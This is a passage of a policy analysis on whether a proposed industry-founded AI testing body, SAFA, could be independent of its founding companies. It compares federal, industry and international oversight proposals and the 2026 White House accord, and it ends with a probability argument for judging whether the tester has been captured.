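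The companies' need for an exemption could help make SAFA more independent. Congress could refuse to grant one unless the founders accepted an independent majority on the board, membership open to rivals and a duty to publish findings. The government would then have as much power as a founder to refuse the deal, though it could also use that power to demand favours.

### Companies outside the founding group

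SAFA's first evaluations may not cover Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. If SAFA sets the threshold for a frontier model just above Meta's best model, a large developer will go untested, but if it sets the threshold just below, Meta can complain that its competitors chose it.

Once developers publish an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall the model, so SAFA might reasonably conclude that open models need stricter tests before release. That conclusion would also help companies that mainly sell closed models, although Google and OpenAI have released open ones too. Hassabis proposed a voting seat for open-model developers, which would let them challenge weak arguments for stricter tests. But it isn't clear whether the current plan includes that seat, and 李 reports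 fears in the industry that these developers will have little part in setting standards.

The companies' best defence is that they can provide expertise and act quickly. Hassabis argues that a testing body needs industry money to attract world-class staff and pay for computing power. He also wants it to update its tests about every three months. CAISI is short of money, and Congress still hasn't passed a law to establish it permanently.

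The argument about expertise supports industry funding more than industry control. Britain's institute has hired specialists with government money, and a law could make developers pay for a tester without letting them choose its head. The argument about speed is more convincing because three companies can sign a contract much sooner than Congress can pass a law.

However, a quick start may not lead to anything stronger. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has said that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard", TechCentral reports. He pointed out that comparable international bodies in finance worked because breaking their standards carried penalties. He also warned that a process limited to companies could let governments merely appear to be acting. Similarly, one person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum thinks companies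 and officials sometimes create organisations mainly to answer public concern, 李 reports.

### Amodei's federal agency

The leaders of the three companies planning SAFA have each proposed a different kind of overseer, and Axios likens these overseers to existing institutions. Amodei would give the final decision to the government.

| | Existing model | Who would decide | Power over AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
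| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews that could become a condition of sale |
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | Could make access to markets and frontier models depend on certification |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wants compulsory outside audits and a government that can stop a dangerous model as it would ground an unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026). Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, each developer would engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's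 own tests and risk reports. Compulsory publication would make a bad result harder to hide, but a developer that chose its own evaluator could still look for a lenient one.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to any new agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He fears that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese companies faced no such delays (Fortune, 2026). An understaffed agency could cause such queues, but so could an industry body if its approval were compulsory, as Hassabis eventually wants.

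A federal agency would be more independent of the companies than SAFA but much less independent of the president. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss its head at will and might then use the agency against a company he disliked. In November, months after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Amodei was still asking for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. He seems to think a weak overseer is a greater danger than a politically controlled one.

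OpenAI proposed a weaker regime for the United States eight days before Anthropic published its framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator OpenAI proposed couldn't block a model's release.

Disagreements between the founding companies could weaken SAFA at first but protect it later. Each company can refuse to join if SAFA gets a power it dislikes, so the company that wants the weakest body has the most influence over SAFA's first rules. If Anthropic wanted SAFA to be able to block releases and OpenAI didn't, SAFA would probably start without that power. But if all the founders had to agree to overrule SAFA, Anthropic could later protect a strict decision that was within SAFA's powers by refusing to overrule it.

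### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which created no oversight body. Any of the companies could have refused to sign, though one refusal might not have stopped the others.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should then assess both, and an independent committee of the company's board should make sure managers fix any problems. The National Law Review notes that the accord includes no penalties, no standards for auditors and no duty to publish audit reports. The accord also doesn't assign a federal agency to supervise compliance.

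The White House has since added deadlines. Its AI task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing these deadlines.

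The accord therefore leaves six separate systems of checks, with no joint body to support an auditor who angers a client.

AI Central, an opinion blog, complains that the accord's terms are weaker than what any signatory had publicly demanded. This is fair of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive had spoken against new rules. Their presence may explain the weak terms, since even the most reluctant of the six companies had to be willing to sign. The White House may also have wanted weak terms, so the accord is only limited evidence that adding founders lowers standards.

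The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, defends the accord's flexibility, including the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence. It suggests that the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise. That would give the accord some force, but the president now controls the FTC, so enforcement would depend on the administration. A broken promise would also be hard to prove, because the accord is only 308 words long and mostly describes what companies "should" do. Cato does worry that the accord sets no limits on how the government might punish a company.

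SAFA could fill part of this gap by certifying the auditors, but three of the accord's six signatories would then decide who was qualified to audit the other three.

### How to tell whether it is independent

Outsiders could learn more from SAFA's decisions than from its charter. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a power to stop an AI system is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, because a good overseer may persuade a developer to change course before a stop is needed. SAFA could publish the number of changed decisions even if it kept technical details secret.

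A published finding against a founder would be good evidence of independence, and a long series of favourable reports should raise suspicion. Suppose an independent tester would report a serious problem in 20 per cent of the founders' models, a tester captured by the founders would do so in only 2 per cent, and a reader initially thinks SAFA is equally likely to be either. An independent tester would issue ten reports with no serious criticism about 11 per cent of the time, and a captured one about 82 per cent of the time, so after seeing ten such reports the reader should put the chance of capture at about 88 per cent. If one of the ten had reported a serious problem, the chance would be about 38 per cent.

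This calculation depends on how safe the models really are. If an independent tester would find serious problems in only 5 per cent of them, ten favourable reports would raise the chance of capture to just 58 per cent. Outside researchers could test some of the same models after release. If they kept finding serious problems that SAFA had missed or left out of its reports, readers would have a much better reason to distrust it.

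A SAFA report criticising a developer outside the founding group would be weak evidence of its independence, because the founders might welcome it. A report criticising Google would be stronger evidence, although OpenAI and Anthropic could still benefit from it. The most convincing evidence would be a report criticising a practice that all three profit from, such as releasing models before testers have had enough time. If the companies then delayed their next releases, renewed SAFA's budget and did not replace its head, it would be hard to argue that they controlled it.
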